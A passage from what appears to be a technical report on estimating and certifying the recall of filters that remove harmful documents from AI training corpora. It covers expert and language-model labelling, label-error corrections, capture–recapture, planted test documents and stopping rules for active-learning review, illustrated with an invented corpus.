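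Suppose an evaluator of the invented corpus draws 2 million kept documents at random, of which about 101 are misses. A language model screens them all, flagging 90% of the target documents and 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Experts then read every flagged document (about 91 misses and 2,000 false alarms) and a random 20,000 of the unflagged ones. The resulting estimate of the number of misses among all kept documents has a standard error of about 6,600. If the experts instead read 22,000 random kept documents without the model, the standard error would be about 19,000, nearly as large as the number of misses itself.

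The guarantee doesn't improve here either. In nine audits out of ten, the experts find no target material among the 20,000 documents that the model passed. The exact bound then allows up to about 59,000 target documents that both the filter and the model missed. Without a language model, 20,000 clean labels would give the same bound, because the documents the model passes make up 99.9% of the kept pile.

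An evaluator can skip those 20,000 documents by assuming that the model catches at least a certain share of misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the upper bound for an imperfect labeller is the usual bound divided by that share. In the example, the 91 confirmed misses imply that the kept pile contains at most 21,400 misses that the model would flag. If the model catches at least 80% of all misses, the pile contains at most 26,800 in total. The experts read only about 2,100 documents to reach this bound.

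The 80% has to hold for the documents that the filter missed, which may be harder to recognise than ordinary target documents. The figure is especially doubtful if the same language model labelled the filter's training data, as happened with HarmFormer. Testing the language model on well-known target documents wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Capture–recapture with a second detector

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. An evaluator can treat the filter and a second detector as the two catches. If the filter removed A target documents, the second detector found B in the whole corpus, and M documents are in both groups, then

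estimated total = A × B / M

estimated recall of the filter = M / B

Suppose the second detector finds 300,000 of the 400,000 target documents in the invented corpus. If it is equally likely to find a document whether or not the filter removed it, 285,000 of those documents will be in the removed pile. The estimated total is then 380,000 × 300,000 / 285,000 = 400,000, and the estimated recall is 95%, both of which match the true values.

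The method also requires little expert labor. If 30% of the documents that the second detector flags are target material, experts could read a random sample of 2,000 flagged documents, find about 600 target documents, and look up how many of those the filter had removed.

However, documents that are hard for one detector are usually hard for another. In the next table, the two detectors work independently among the easy documents and among the hard ones. Their overall recall is the same as before, but both do worse on the hard documents.

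| | Easy documents | Hard documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 360,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 358,200 | 21,800 | 380,000 |
| Found by the second detector | 288,000 | 12,000 | 300,000 |
| In both groups | 286,560 | 6,540 | 293,100 |

The estimated recall is now 293,100 / 300,000 = 97.7%, and the estimated number of misses is about 8,900 instead of 20,000. The second detector finds 77% of the target documents that the filter removed but only 34.5% of those that the filter missed, while the formula assumes that the two rates are equal. If the detector found none of the missed documents, the filter's recall would appear to be 100%.

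Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the exact relationship. The share of target documents that the filter and the second detector both miss equals the share the filter misses, multiplied by the share of those misses that the second detector also misses. In the table this is 5% × 65.5%, or about 3.3%. Measuring the 65.5% requires a random sample of the filter's misses, which the evaluator was trying to avoid collecting.

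HarmFormer's developers ran an informal version of this check with pages from search engines, but search engines probably miss many of the same hard documents as the developers' prompt. The assumption is more plausible if the second detector works very differently from the filter, for example by searching the links between websites instead of their text. With three or more detectors, an evaluator can model some of the dependence between them, but the data still contain no record of the documents that all of them miss.

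### Planted documents and rewritten variants

A developer can also plant known target documents in the corpus before filtering and count how many the filter removes. Experts then don't have to read random documents. If the developer plants 299 documents and the filter removes them all, its recall is at least 99%, at 95% confidence, for the collection from which they were randomly chosen. The planted documents should go through every stage of the pipeline, including any blocklist, and the developer has to remove any that remain before training begins.

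The published tests by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in effect work this way. Such tests can expose a bad filter with little effort. If a filter misses 30 of 299 papers on the topics it was meant to remove, that is enough to show it has a problem, without labeling 59,300 random documents.

Rewriting known target documents can show whether the filter depends on particular wording. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test that takes a random sample of target documents and produces variants of each by a fixed method, such as paraphrasing, misspelling or imitating errors in scanned text. The evaluator can then bound both the average share of variants that get past the filter and the share of documents with at least one variant that gets past it. The second share can be far higher than the first. If every variant had an independent 2% chance of getting through,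 about 18% of documents with ten variants each would have at least one that got through.

To bound the average, the evaluator picks one variant per document at random and counts how many get through. If none get through from 300 documents, then at most 1.2% of variants escape the filter, at 97.5% confidence. This bound covers only the chosen method of rewriting, so a filter that catches every English paraphrase may still miss every Korean translation.

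The source of the original documents also affects how many labels the test needs and what it measures. Finding 300 target documents in a random sample of the whole corpus would take about 300,000 labels. Finding them in the removed pile would take only about 3,200, but the test would then measure only how well the filter handles new versions of documents it has already caught.

Planting and rewriting give no information about forms of target material that the evaluator didn't think to include. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 misses are forum posts in a slang that nobody on the evaluation team knows. The filter would get the same score on the planted documents whether there were no such posts or 15 million.

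### The methods compared

All label costs are for the invented corpus, and all the guarantees also assume that the experts' labels are correct.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of the kept pile | An exact upper bound on misses | Nothing about where the misses are | 59,300 to rule out 20,000 misses, if all are clean |
| Stratified sampling by score | An unbiased estimate and an exact upper bound | Strata and sample sizes fixed before the final labels | About 320,000 to estimate misses within 20%, instead of 1.9 million; 117,000 clean labels to rule out 10,000 misses outside the top 1% |
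| Importance sampling | An estimate that is right on average, with an approximate interval | A known chance of selection for every possible miss, and no extreme weights | Similar to stratified sampling with well-chosen probabilities, and more than simple random sampling with bad ones |
| Two-stage labelling, with a sample of what the model passes | An unbiased estimate and an exact upper bound | Nothing about the model's accuracy | About 22,000 for a standard error of 6,600, but with little improvement in the bound |
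| Two-stage labelling, without that sample | An upper bound on misses | The model catches at least a stated share of the filter's misses | About 2,100 |
| Capture–recapture | None, unless the assumption holds | The second detector finds the same share of the filter's misses as of the documents the filter removed | About 2,000 |
| Planted documents | A lower bound on recall for documents of the planted kind | To say more, that real target documents resemble the planted ones | None, but 299 known target documents to show 99% recall |
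| Rewritten variants | An upper bound on the share of variants that get through | To say more, that the chosen rewriting covers the forms found in the corpus | About 3,200 to find 300 originals in the removed pile, or 300,000 in the whole corpus |

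## Errors in the labels used to judge the filter

All of these guarantees assume that the labels are correct. Even rare labelling errors can distort a recall estimate more than sampling error does.

Suppose an evaluator of the invented corpus samples 59,300 kept documents, about three of which are misses. A labeller who recognises all three but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless documents will also report about 59 false misses. Scaling up from these 62 apparent misses gives an estimate of 416,000 target documents among those kept, when the true number is 20,000, and lowers estimated recall from 95% to about 48%. A larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong estimate.

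The table shows the effect of lower false-alarm rates, assuming the evaluator has the right count for the removed pile.

| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Estimated recall of a filter that catches 95% | Estimated recall of a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% | 99% |

The last column is roughly the highest recall that any filter could demonstrate with such a labeller.

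If the labeller overlooks target documents that the filter missed, the evaluator will undercount the misses. To correct for this, the evaluator has to divide the upper bound on misses by the share that the labeller recognises, as in two-stage labelling. If that share is four-fifths, a bound of 20,000 becomes 25,000. The recall estimate would still be right if the labeller overlooked a fifth of the target documents in both the removed and kept piles, because the two errors would cancel. But the documents that got past the filter are probably harder to recognise. If a filter removed 380,000 target documents and missed 20,000, its recall would be 95%. A labeller who recognised 95% of the removed documents and half of the missed ones would count 361,000 and 10,000, which gives a recall of 97.3%.

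### False alarms at TREC

False alarms of this kind may have distorted the results of a major e-discovery evaluation. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares search methods on shared collections. In its 2009 Legal Track, teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents relevant to mock lawsuits. Reviewers labelled a sample from the whole collection, and the teams could appeal labels they thought were wrong.

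In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) report that for four topics, the best submissions had an estimated recall of under 20% before the appeals and about 80% afterwards. The sample represented more than 700,000 non-relevant documents, and they argue that an ordinary false-alarm rate, far below 1%, would be enough to count several thousand of these as relevant. William Webber and others had instead blamed bias among the reviewers. The cause matters when designing an audit, because extra reviewers can outvote random errors but not a bias they share.

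### Correcting for known error rates

If the evaluator knows how often the labeller errs, a standard formula can correct the estimate. It uses the labeller's sensitivity (the share of target documents it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless documents it passes). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flagged documents:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

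Solving for the true prevalence gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the apparent prevalence is about 0.10505%. Subtracting the 0.1% of false alarms leaves 0.00505%, or 1 in 19,800, which is correct.

The correction is error-prone because its result is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Suppose the evaluator believes that the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents. If the real rate is 0.105%, the corrected number of misses doubles to about 40,000. If the real rate is 0.095%, the correction leaves almost no misses.

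Measuring the labeller's false-alarm rate precisely enough takes more work than the correction saves. To estimate the 20,000 misses to within 20% with the correction, experts would have to check the labeller on about 38 million harmless documents, even if it had read every kept document. Without the labeller, they could get the same precision by reading 1.9 million random kept documents. The first number is about 20 times the second because the false-alarm rate is about 20 times the elusion.

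Recent studies that use language models as judges have run into this problem at much higher prevalences:

- In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model decided whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. It wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set, so the researchers set the corrected prevalence to zero whenever the model flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs. In the invented corpus, 3.2% of the kept pile would be more than 12 million documents.
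- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four rates using a specificity that rested on three labels. Three of the four came out below zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for when the error rates come from a calibration set, and a way to allocate the calibration labels that narrows it. For a rare target, a valid interval would be wide, so the correction could establish little. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero.

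### Sending every apparent miss to experts

A more practical remedy is to have experts reread every document the first labeller flagged, about 62 in the sample of 59,300. If the experts reject the 59 false misses and confirm the three real ones, the estimate returns to 95%.

However, the false alarms are likely to be difficult cases. If an expert wrongly confirmed 5% of them, about three would remain, and the estimated number of misses would still be twice the true figure. Having three experts read all 62 documents and taking the majority verdict would reduce the number of remaining false alarms to 0.4 on average, if the experts err independently. This takes 186 readings, which is less than a day's work for one person at the rate of 300 documents a day used earlier.

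Rereading can only remove misses from the count, so it tends to favour the filter. If the first labeller and the experts each recognise 90% of real misses, only 81% are counted after both readings, and correcting for this raises a bound of 20,000 to about 24,700. Critics of TREC made a related complaint that its appeals process had biased the final labels in favour of the participating teams.

Experts who know that they are reviewing apparent misses may also be influenced by the first verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people checked the model's labels on a form that showed the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases them towards agreeing with it. In their 2020 chapter, Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling together samples from all parts of a collection and hiding each document's source from the reviewer. A filter's evaluator could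 mix the apparent misses with target documents from the removed pile and with documents that the first labeller passed.

Rereading the flagged documents doesn't reveal harmful documents that both the filter and the first labeller missed. To account for these, the evaluator needs either the random sample of passed documents described under two-stage labelling or a defensible figure for the labeller's sensitivity.

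### How much human reviewers disagree

The TREC appeals offer a detailed record of reviewers' mistakes. In the first round, law students, lawyers and professional reviewers reviewed 49,285 documents on seven topics. Teams appealed 2,976 of the reviewers' labels, and the senior lawyers responsible for each topic upheld 89% of the appeals. They overturned 29% of all "relevant" labels but under 3% of the "not relevant" ones. The share of "relevant" labels they overturned ranged from 2.5% to 60% by topic.

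Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, reread a sample of the overturned labels to find out whether the documents were ambiguous. They judged only about 5% to be arguable, though they had expected most to be, and found that in almost all the other cases the first reviewer had made a mistake. The senior lawyers were fallible too. Grossman, who had been the authority for one topic, later reread ten documents on which Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. Without seeing her earlier decisions, she reversed three and called two more arguable.

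Each stage of this exercise selected controversial documents, so Grossman and Cormack warn against using the results as error rates for the whole collection. Both had also taken part in the evaluation they were studying.

Other measurements show that disagreement is common:

- *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019) cites a range of 0.31 to 0.59 for Cohen's kappa in e-discovery. This is a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.
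- Detailed instructions may not help much. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, gave two reviewers either a general description of a topic or detailed guidelines, and found no significant increase in agreement with the guidelines.
- Cormack and Grossman studied a state archivist who had reviewed 401,960 emails from the administration of a Virginia governor. At least two years later, he relabelled a sample without seeing his original decisions. Of the documents he would have called relevant on either occasion, he chose between 60% and 81% both times, depending on the category.

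A second or third reading will resolve most disagreements if they are slips, but if the definition is ambiguous, more readings will only show which interpretation is more popular. The 2012 article supports the view that most disagreements are slips, while the same authors' 2020 chapter attributes disagreement to the subjectivity of relevance. A filter developer can find out which applies by asking reviewers who disagree for their reasons, and can then clarify the definition before drawing the certification sample.

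### The highest recall anyone can demonstrate

According to the 2020 chapter, when two competent teams label the same documents, each finds at most about 70% of what the other calls relevant. A competent review would therefore score only about 70% recall against an independent reviewer's labels. Grossman and Cormack conclude that a recall figure means little without an account of how the reference labels were made.

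The 70% ceiling applies to reviewers who try to pick out only the relevant documents. It does not by itself rule out certifying 95% recall for a training-data filter, because a filter can remove many irrelevant documents as well. In their 2017 experiments, Cormack and Grossman used 49 topics from an older TREC collection to simulate a review in which software chose documents for a person to read. The software's choices included 94% of the documents that independent reviewers had called relevant, though only 6% of its choices were relevant. After the simulated person discarded the documents they considered irrelevant, recall fell to 55%.

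The filter in the invented corpus has a precision of 9.5%, so it is more like the software's broad selection than the person's final choice. It can remove most documents that either of two reasonable reviewers would call harmful. The greater obstacle to certifying a high recall is the harmless documents mislabeled as harmful among the 396 million that the filter keeps.

Settling disagreements also raises the recall that a review can demonstrate. The archivist made a third, blind decision on the documents where his first two differed. His original review had an average recall of 95% against the resulting labels. That figure is biased upward because the same man did the review and supplied the reference labels.

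### Language models as labellers

A language model can label millions of documents, but recent tests suggest that its recall may be no better than a person's. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and models judge from titles and abstracts which of 1,131 papers might belong in a review about the social meaning of gaze. In seven runs with versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from March 2026, the models kept 66–84% of the 316 papers later confirmed as eligible. A single researcher and a team of four assistants each kept 82–83%.

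Batch size seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.4 kept 83% of the eligible papers when it received about 100 at a time, and 67% when it received all 1,131 at once. A certificate that relies on a model's labels should therefore specify the whole labelling procedure, including the instructions and batch size.

Two runs of GPT-5.4 using an identical procedure agreed on 91.7% of papers and had nearly the same recall, but they disagreed on whether to keep 29 eligible papers. Both runs missed another 40. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about nine. Running the same model several times and combining the answers can therefore correct some of its mistakes, but many will recur.

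The researcher and the team of assistants missed only six of the same papers, which is close to what independent errors would produce. This comparison favours the humans, because the study checked eligibility only for papers kept by at least one of four screening procedures, two of them human. It could therefore detect a paper that both the researcher and the assistants had missed only if a model had kept it. For the same reason, Figalová and colleagues call their recall figures "operational", and true recall could be lower for every method.

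Part of a labelling system can also fail while the model itself works. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a customer-service agent that took food and drink orders, with a language model checking its conversations. In one batch, the automatic check caught two of nine recurring problems that people had found. In another, it caught none of 23 defects. But the model had often described such problems in its notes. Its scoring form had no category for errors in the order or its confirmation, so it filed almost all of them under "brand voice", and the final pass-or-fail check didn't use the model's scores. An evaluator should test the whole system's final label, because the recall estimate will use that label.

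E-discovery doesn't yet have an independent benchmark for language models. Cameron's *Comment* (2026) reports Maura Grossman's view that the profession has deployed them without first completing independent validation.

### Blind spots shared by filter and labeller

The labelling errors that most threaten a recall certificate are the ones the filter also makes. Suppose the filter and the labeller learned from the same labels, and the labeller also fails to recognise 15,000 of the filter's 20,000 misses in the invented corpus. A perfect count of everything the labeller can recognise would give a recall of 380,000 / 385,000 = 98.7%, when the true recall is 95%.

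Cormack and Grossman explain that, at high recall, comparing a method with imperfect reference labels partly tests whether it reproduces the labels' flaws. A method with similar flaws can reproduce systematic errors, though not random ones. A very high score against a language model's labels may therefore be a warning sign when the same model labelled the filter's training data, as with HarmFormer, or when one classifier does both jobs, as in part of Glarou and Jaggi's evaluation.

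Using a model from another company reduces the most obvious dependence, but models trained on similar web text may still miss the same material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested whether its judge favoured the one model, of the four assessed, that came from the judge's own company. The judge's net error on that model's output was almost the same as on the others'. But net error can hide mistakes that cancel out. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives in all, and only the difference of 8 affected the overall rate. For a filter, the errors to look for are target documents that both the filter and the labeller passed.

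### Combining many machine labels with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use machine labels without having to trust them. The machine labels a large set of documents, and experts label a small random sample from the same set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++, which in plain terms is:

estimated prevalence = E + λ × (M_all − M_sample)

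E is the share of the small sample that the experts call target material. M_sample is the share of that sample that the machine flags, and M_all is the share it flags in the large set. The weight λ determines how much the machine's labels count. The original method sets λ to 1, while PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

The machine's labelling errors affect M_all and M_sample equally on average, so they cancel. Inaccurate machine labels can make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as the experts' labels are correct and their sample is random. The confidence interval is approximate and relies on large samples.

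If the calibration labels come from elsewhere, the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the stronger assumption that the labeller errs at the same rates on the new documents. But an evaluator can then reuse those error rates for other filters, whereas prediction-powered inference requires a new expert-labelled sample for each new set of documents a filter keeps.

The method can save a lot of expert labeling when the target material is common. Suppose a machine labels the whole removed pile of the invented corpus, flagging 90% of the target documents and 1% of the harmless ones. With the best λ, about 2,000 expert labels then give as precise an estimate of the number of target documents as 10,000 would without the machine. However, the removed pile is not the main source of uncertainty.

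In the kept pile, the gain almost vanishes. Suppose the machine flags 90% of the misses and 1 in 1,000 harmless documents, and experts read 22,000 random documents:

| Method | Standard error of the estimated 20,000 misses |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 19,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 85,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ, about 0.04 | 18,600 |

With λ = 1, the machine's many false alarms make the estimate much worse. PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine's labels almost no weight. In about a third of such samples, the experts would find no misses, and the usual interval would fail. The two-stage design had a standard error of about 6,600 for the same amount of expert reading, because the experts read every flagged document instead of a purely random sample. Good machine labels are most useful here for choosing which documents the experts read.

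### Material that reviewers may not read

Some target material is illegal or dangerous for ordinary reviewers to see. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and US federal law has no general exemption for research. Detailed information about nuclear weapons is often classified. Text about biological weapons may be legal to read, but a developer still has good reason not to collect the most dangerous examples and circulate them among contractors.

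For illegal images, the evaluator needs an organisation with legal authority to examine them. In the audit of LAION-5B, David Thiel matched images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material and relied on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to verify suspected matches. Labellers of classified weapons information would need the right clearance, and would usually work in government or its laboratories. They could label a random sample and return only the counts, which are enough to calculate a recall bound. The developer would have to trust those counts or ask a second authorised group to repeat part of the work.

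Random sampling carries its own risk because nobody knows in advance which documents are dangerous. Before anyone opens a sample of images, the evaluator should check it against the available fingerprint lists and agree on how to handle any suspected match. For text, a language model could screen the sample first and send anything suspicious to the authorised readers. Other staff could then check a random part of the rest, with instructions to stop reading and pass on anything that looks dangerous.

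Without authorised readers, an evaluator can still certify some more limited claims. For example, the evaluator can use a broader definition that ordinary reviewers can apply safely, such as all sexual images or all documents about a particular pathogen. If at most 20,000 documents on the broad topic remain, then at most 20,000 dangerous ones do. However, recall for the broad topic doesn't establish recall for the dangerous documents. If only 1,000 documents on the topic are dangerous, a filter could have 95% recall for the topic and still miss all of them.

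Fingerprint matching can check the entire kept pile, rather than a sample, for recognisable copies of listed images. An authorised organisation could also run the developer's filter on its own collection and report how many items it caught, as in a test with planted documents. Neither method can establish an upper limit on the number of unlisted images in the training data.

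## Continuous active learning and the trouble with stopping on an estimate

Reading random documents from the kept pile of the invented corpus turns up about one miss per 19,800 documents. A developer who only wants to find target documents can find them much faster by letting a classifier choose what to read. In continuous active learning, reviewers read the documents that a classifier ranks highest, and the classifier learns from each batch of their decisions. But the documents found this way don't show how many are left, so it is hard to know when to stop.

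### The procedure

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version that can start from a single document:

1. Find one relevant document with an ordinary search, or write one from the description of the topic. This is the seed.
2. Add 100 random documents to the training set and label them "not relevant" for now. When relevant documents are rare, nearly all of these labels will be right.
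3. Train a classifier on the training set, then take the random documents out again.
4. Rank the unread documents by score and have a reviewer label the top batch. The first batch is a single document.
5. Add the newly labelled documents to the training set, make the next batch about a tenth larger, and return to step 2.
6. Stop after reviewing "a sufficient number of relevant documents".

On four topics from TREC's 2009 Legal Track, an earlier version reached 75% recall after reviewers read between 6,000 and 11,000 documents. Many other active-learning methods give reviewers the documents that are hardest for the classifier to label. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier research in which choosing the documents most likely to be relevant worked well when few were relevant, as in a training corpus.

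A filter developer could use the procedure before building the filter, to gather target documents for training it. The developer could also use it after filtering, to find misses among the kept documents, with some of the removed documents as seeds. Each confirmed miss can then be removed, and the count of confirmed misses is a minimum for the total. If a safety case allows 5,000 misses and the reviewers have confirmed 5,001, the filter has failed and they can stop reading. But if they have confirmed 3,000 and new misses seem to be getting rare, they can't conclude that the filter passes. The procedure's classifier learned from documents that the filter caught, so it may rank a forum post in unfamiliar slang near the bottom, just as the filter did.

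Lewis and colleagues call this kind of search a one-phase review, because training and reviewing continue together until the end. In a two-phase review, the team stops training and uses the final classifier to select a large set of documents, which other, often cheaper, reviewers then read. Building a training-data filter is like a two-phase review in which nobody reads the selected documents. The developer has to decide when to stop training and where to set the score threshold, but can then test the finished filter on a fresh sample. In a one-phase review, recall rises with every batch, and the only decision is when to stop.

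### Why the last documents cost the most

A good ranking puts the most recognisably relevant documents first, so relevant documents become sparser as the review goes on. Reviewers must read about ten documents to find each relevant one when a tenth of a batch is relevant, and about a thousand when the share is one in a thousand.

The size of the effect can be worked out from Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*. They compare stopping rules with an ideal rule that knows all the answers and stops as soon as it reaches the target. For 45 subject categories in a collection of about 161,000 Reuters news articles, their results imply these average costs for the ideal rule:

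| Recall target | Share of the collection read | Articles read |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4% | 2,300 |
| 80% | 1.7% | 2,700 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 3,500 |
| 100% | 26% | 42,000 |

Going from 70% to 90% recall requires reviewing about 1,300 more articles, and the last 10% requires another 38,500. Some of those final articles may be labelling errors that no sensible ranking would put near the top. Even so, a filter developer who wants 99% recall is aiming for the range where small gains require reviewing many more articles.

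### Stopping when the yield falls

Many stopping rules treat a falling yield as a sign that the review is nearly complete. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026), a survey of research papers, planned to stop screening once fewer than 5% of results qualified in two consecutive blocks of 50. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a screening tool that offers continuous active learning and can stop after a chosen number of irrelevant records in a row. Such a run can easily occur while relevant records remain unread. If 1 in 100 unread records is relevant and the classifier can't recognise the relevant ones, there is a 37% chance that the next 100 records will all be irrelevant.

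The knee rule looks at the whole course of the review. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), plot the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually climbs steeply and then flattens, and the bend is the knee. After each batch, the rule compares the yield before and after the knee:

slope ratio = (share relevant before the knee) / (share relevant after the knee)

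The rule adds one to the count of relevant documents after the knee, so that the ratio stays finite when no relevant documents appear there. Once the review has found at least 150 relevant documents, it stops when the ratio reaches 6. If it has found fewer, the required ratio is higher, up to 156 when it has found none. The review must also cover at least 1,000 documents before it can stop.

Suppose 700 of the first 1,000 documents are relevant and 115 of the next 1,000. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.116, or just over 6, so the review stops, although about one document in nine is still relevant. The rule was designed for a recall of 70%, and it can miss many relevant documents.

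Cormack and Grossman's budget rule is more cautious when relevant documents are rare. It also requires a slope ratio of 6, but the review must first have covered at least

10 × (documents in the collection) / (relevant documents found so far)

This is an upper limit on the average number of random documents someone would have to read to find ten relevant ones. The review also stops if it has covered 75% of the collection. For the invented kept pile, the rule would require reviewers to read at least 198,000 documents even if they had found all 20,000 misses, and 1.98 million if they had found 2,000.

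On eight test collections with 555 topics, the knee rule reached 70% recall on 93% to 100% of the topics in each collection, and the budget rule did so on 97% to 100%. In one collection of 804,414 articles, the knee rule required reading about 3,900 articles per topic, and the budget rule about 144,000. Cormack and Grossman tuned the rules on one of the eight collections and on a private set of about 300,000 documents reviewed by attorneys, and used the other seven collections only for testing.

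The rules did less well in a later comparison. In *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) simulated 450 reviews of Reuters articles, using ten seeds for each of 45 categories. They report each rule's mean squared error against several recall targets. For a rule that ignores the target, this error is s² + (m − t)², where m is the average recall when the rule stops, s is its standard deviation and t is the target. Solving for m and s gives the middle columns below. The last column compares the total reading with an ideal stop at 90% recall, including the reading still needed when a rule stops early.

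| Rule | Average recall | Standard deviation | Cost for 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first batch with at most 10% relevant | 44% | 43 points | 10.3 times the ideal |
| The same, but wait three more batches | 67% | 35 points | 3.6 times |
| Knee | 81% | 14 points | 2.4 times |
| Budget | 83% | 12 points | 3.4 times |

Low batch precision was a poor guide because it can mean either that few relevant documents remain or that the classifier is still undertrained. The knee rule averaged 94% recall on Reuters categories in Cormack and Grossman's tests, but 81% here. Yang and colleagues used a different classifier, fixed batches of 200 and a fifth of the collection, any of which could explain the gap. A developer with a new corpus can't know in advance which result to expect.

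### Stopping at an estimated total

In the countdown method, the evaluator uses a random sample of the collection to estimate the total number of relevant documents. The review stops when the number of relevant documents found reaches that estimate, or a chosen share of it.

Suppose an evaluator samples 99,000 documents from the kept pile in the invented example. The sample should contain about five of the 20,000 misses, and each one it contains adds 4,000 to the estimated total. If it contains three, the estimate is 12,000, and a review that stops after finding that many will have a true recall of 60%. If the review continued and found 15,000, its estimated recall would be 125%. If the sample contains seven misses, the estimate is 28,000, and the reviewers will read all 396 million documents without reaching it. With this sample size, the review stops too early 44% of the time and fails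 to reach its goal 38% of the time. Lewis and colleagues identify both flaws and add that the method makes no allowance for sampling error.

Another way to estimate the total is to use the classifier's own confidence. If its scores are accurate probabilities of relevance, adding them up over the unread documents gives the expected number of relevant ones. Yang and colleagues' Quant rule estimates recall as

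(sum of probabilities over read documents) / (sum of probabilities over all documents)

and stops when this reaches the target. A variant called QuantCI waits until the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval reaches it. QuantCI had the lowest average error of the ten rules tested across five recall targets, but at a target of 90% its typical error was still about 14 points. Quant tended to stop too early in categories that were hard to classify, because the classifier gave low probabilities to the relevant documents it hadn't found.

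That weakness is serious for a filter because the documents it misses often look harmless to a classifier. The sum is also very sensitive to small errors when the target is rare. Overstating every probability by 1 in 10,000 would add 39,600 imaginary misses to the kept pile, almost twice the real number.

### Learned rules and rules based on decisions

Bin-Hezam and Stevenson's method, GRLStop, trains a neural network to decide when to stop. It divides a ranked collection into 100 batches. After each batch, the network receives the share of relevant documents in the batches already read, a classifier's predictions for the rest, and the recall target. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on past reviews with known answers. The total reward is highest when the network stops at the batch where recall reaches the target, and decreases the earlier or later it stops.

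They tested it on medical literature reviews from three years, two collections of emails and the Reuters articles. With a target of 90%, these were the results:

| Collection | Average recall | Topics that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 94% | 77% |
| Medical reviews, 2018 | 87% | 70% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 84% | 70% |
| Enron emails (two topics) | 91% | 50% |
| Jeb Bush emails | 95% | 94% |
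| Reuters articles | 92% | 64% |

Average recall on the Reuters articles was above the target, but more than a third of the topics fell short. Another version, with a reward that favoured recall over savings, reached the target on 82% to 100% of topics, depending on the collection. These results may not hold for a new corpus, because nothing ensures that it will resemble the reviews on which the network trained.

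Two rules from 2026 replace the recall target with a test of whether more reading is likely to change a decision. The rule in Fletcher and Stevenson's *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) multiplies the chance that the next document contains useful evidence by the value of removing all uncertainty about the decision, and continues only while the product exceeds the cost of reading a document. In one test on patent applications, where a single earlier invention can be enough to reject an application, the rule stopped after an average of 3.4 documents, having found 8% of the relevant ones, and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A rule that aimed for a recall target led to the right decision every time but required reading 2,148 documents, which cost more than the extra accuracy was worth under the paper's assumptions.

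Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, apply a similar idea to research on medical tests, but they use confidence in a test's estimated accuracy rather than in a classifier's scores. One of their rules stops when the estimate is at least a margin of error away from the accuracy a doctor would require. On 135 questions, it stopped after finding 31% of the relevant studies for the false positive rate and 42% for sensitivity. Its conclusions matched those from all the evidence 97% and 93% of the time, respectively.

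Stopping this early makes sense when additional documents would repeat the same evidence. In a training corpus, a model can learn from each remaining document, even one that would not change an evaluator's conclusions.

None of these rules guarantees a level of recall. Most rely on documents that a classifier chose, so extending their results to the unread documents requires an assumption about what the classifier misses. The countdown method uses a random sample but doesn't account for sampling uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the lack of valid guarantees had limited the use of one-phase reviews, and that the model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division covered only two-phase reviews.

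### Sequential bias

To decide when to stop a review, an evaluator can label a random sample of the documents before the review starts and set aside the relevant ones. After each batch, the evaluator checks what share of these the review has found, and stops the first time that share reaches the target recall. Lewis and colleagues describe this rule as widely used, and show that recall at the stopping point averages below the target.

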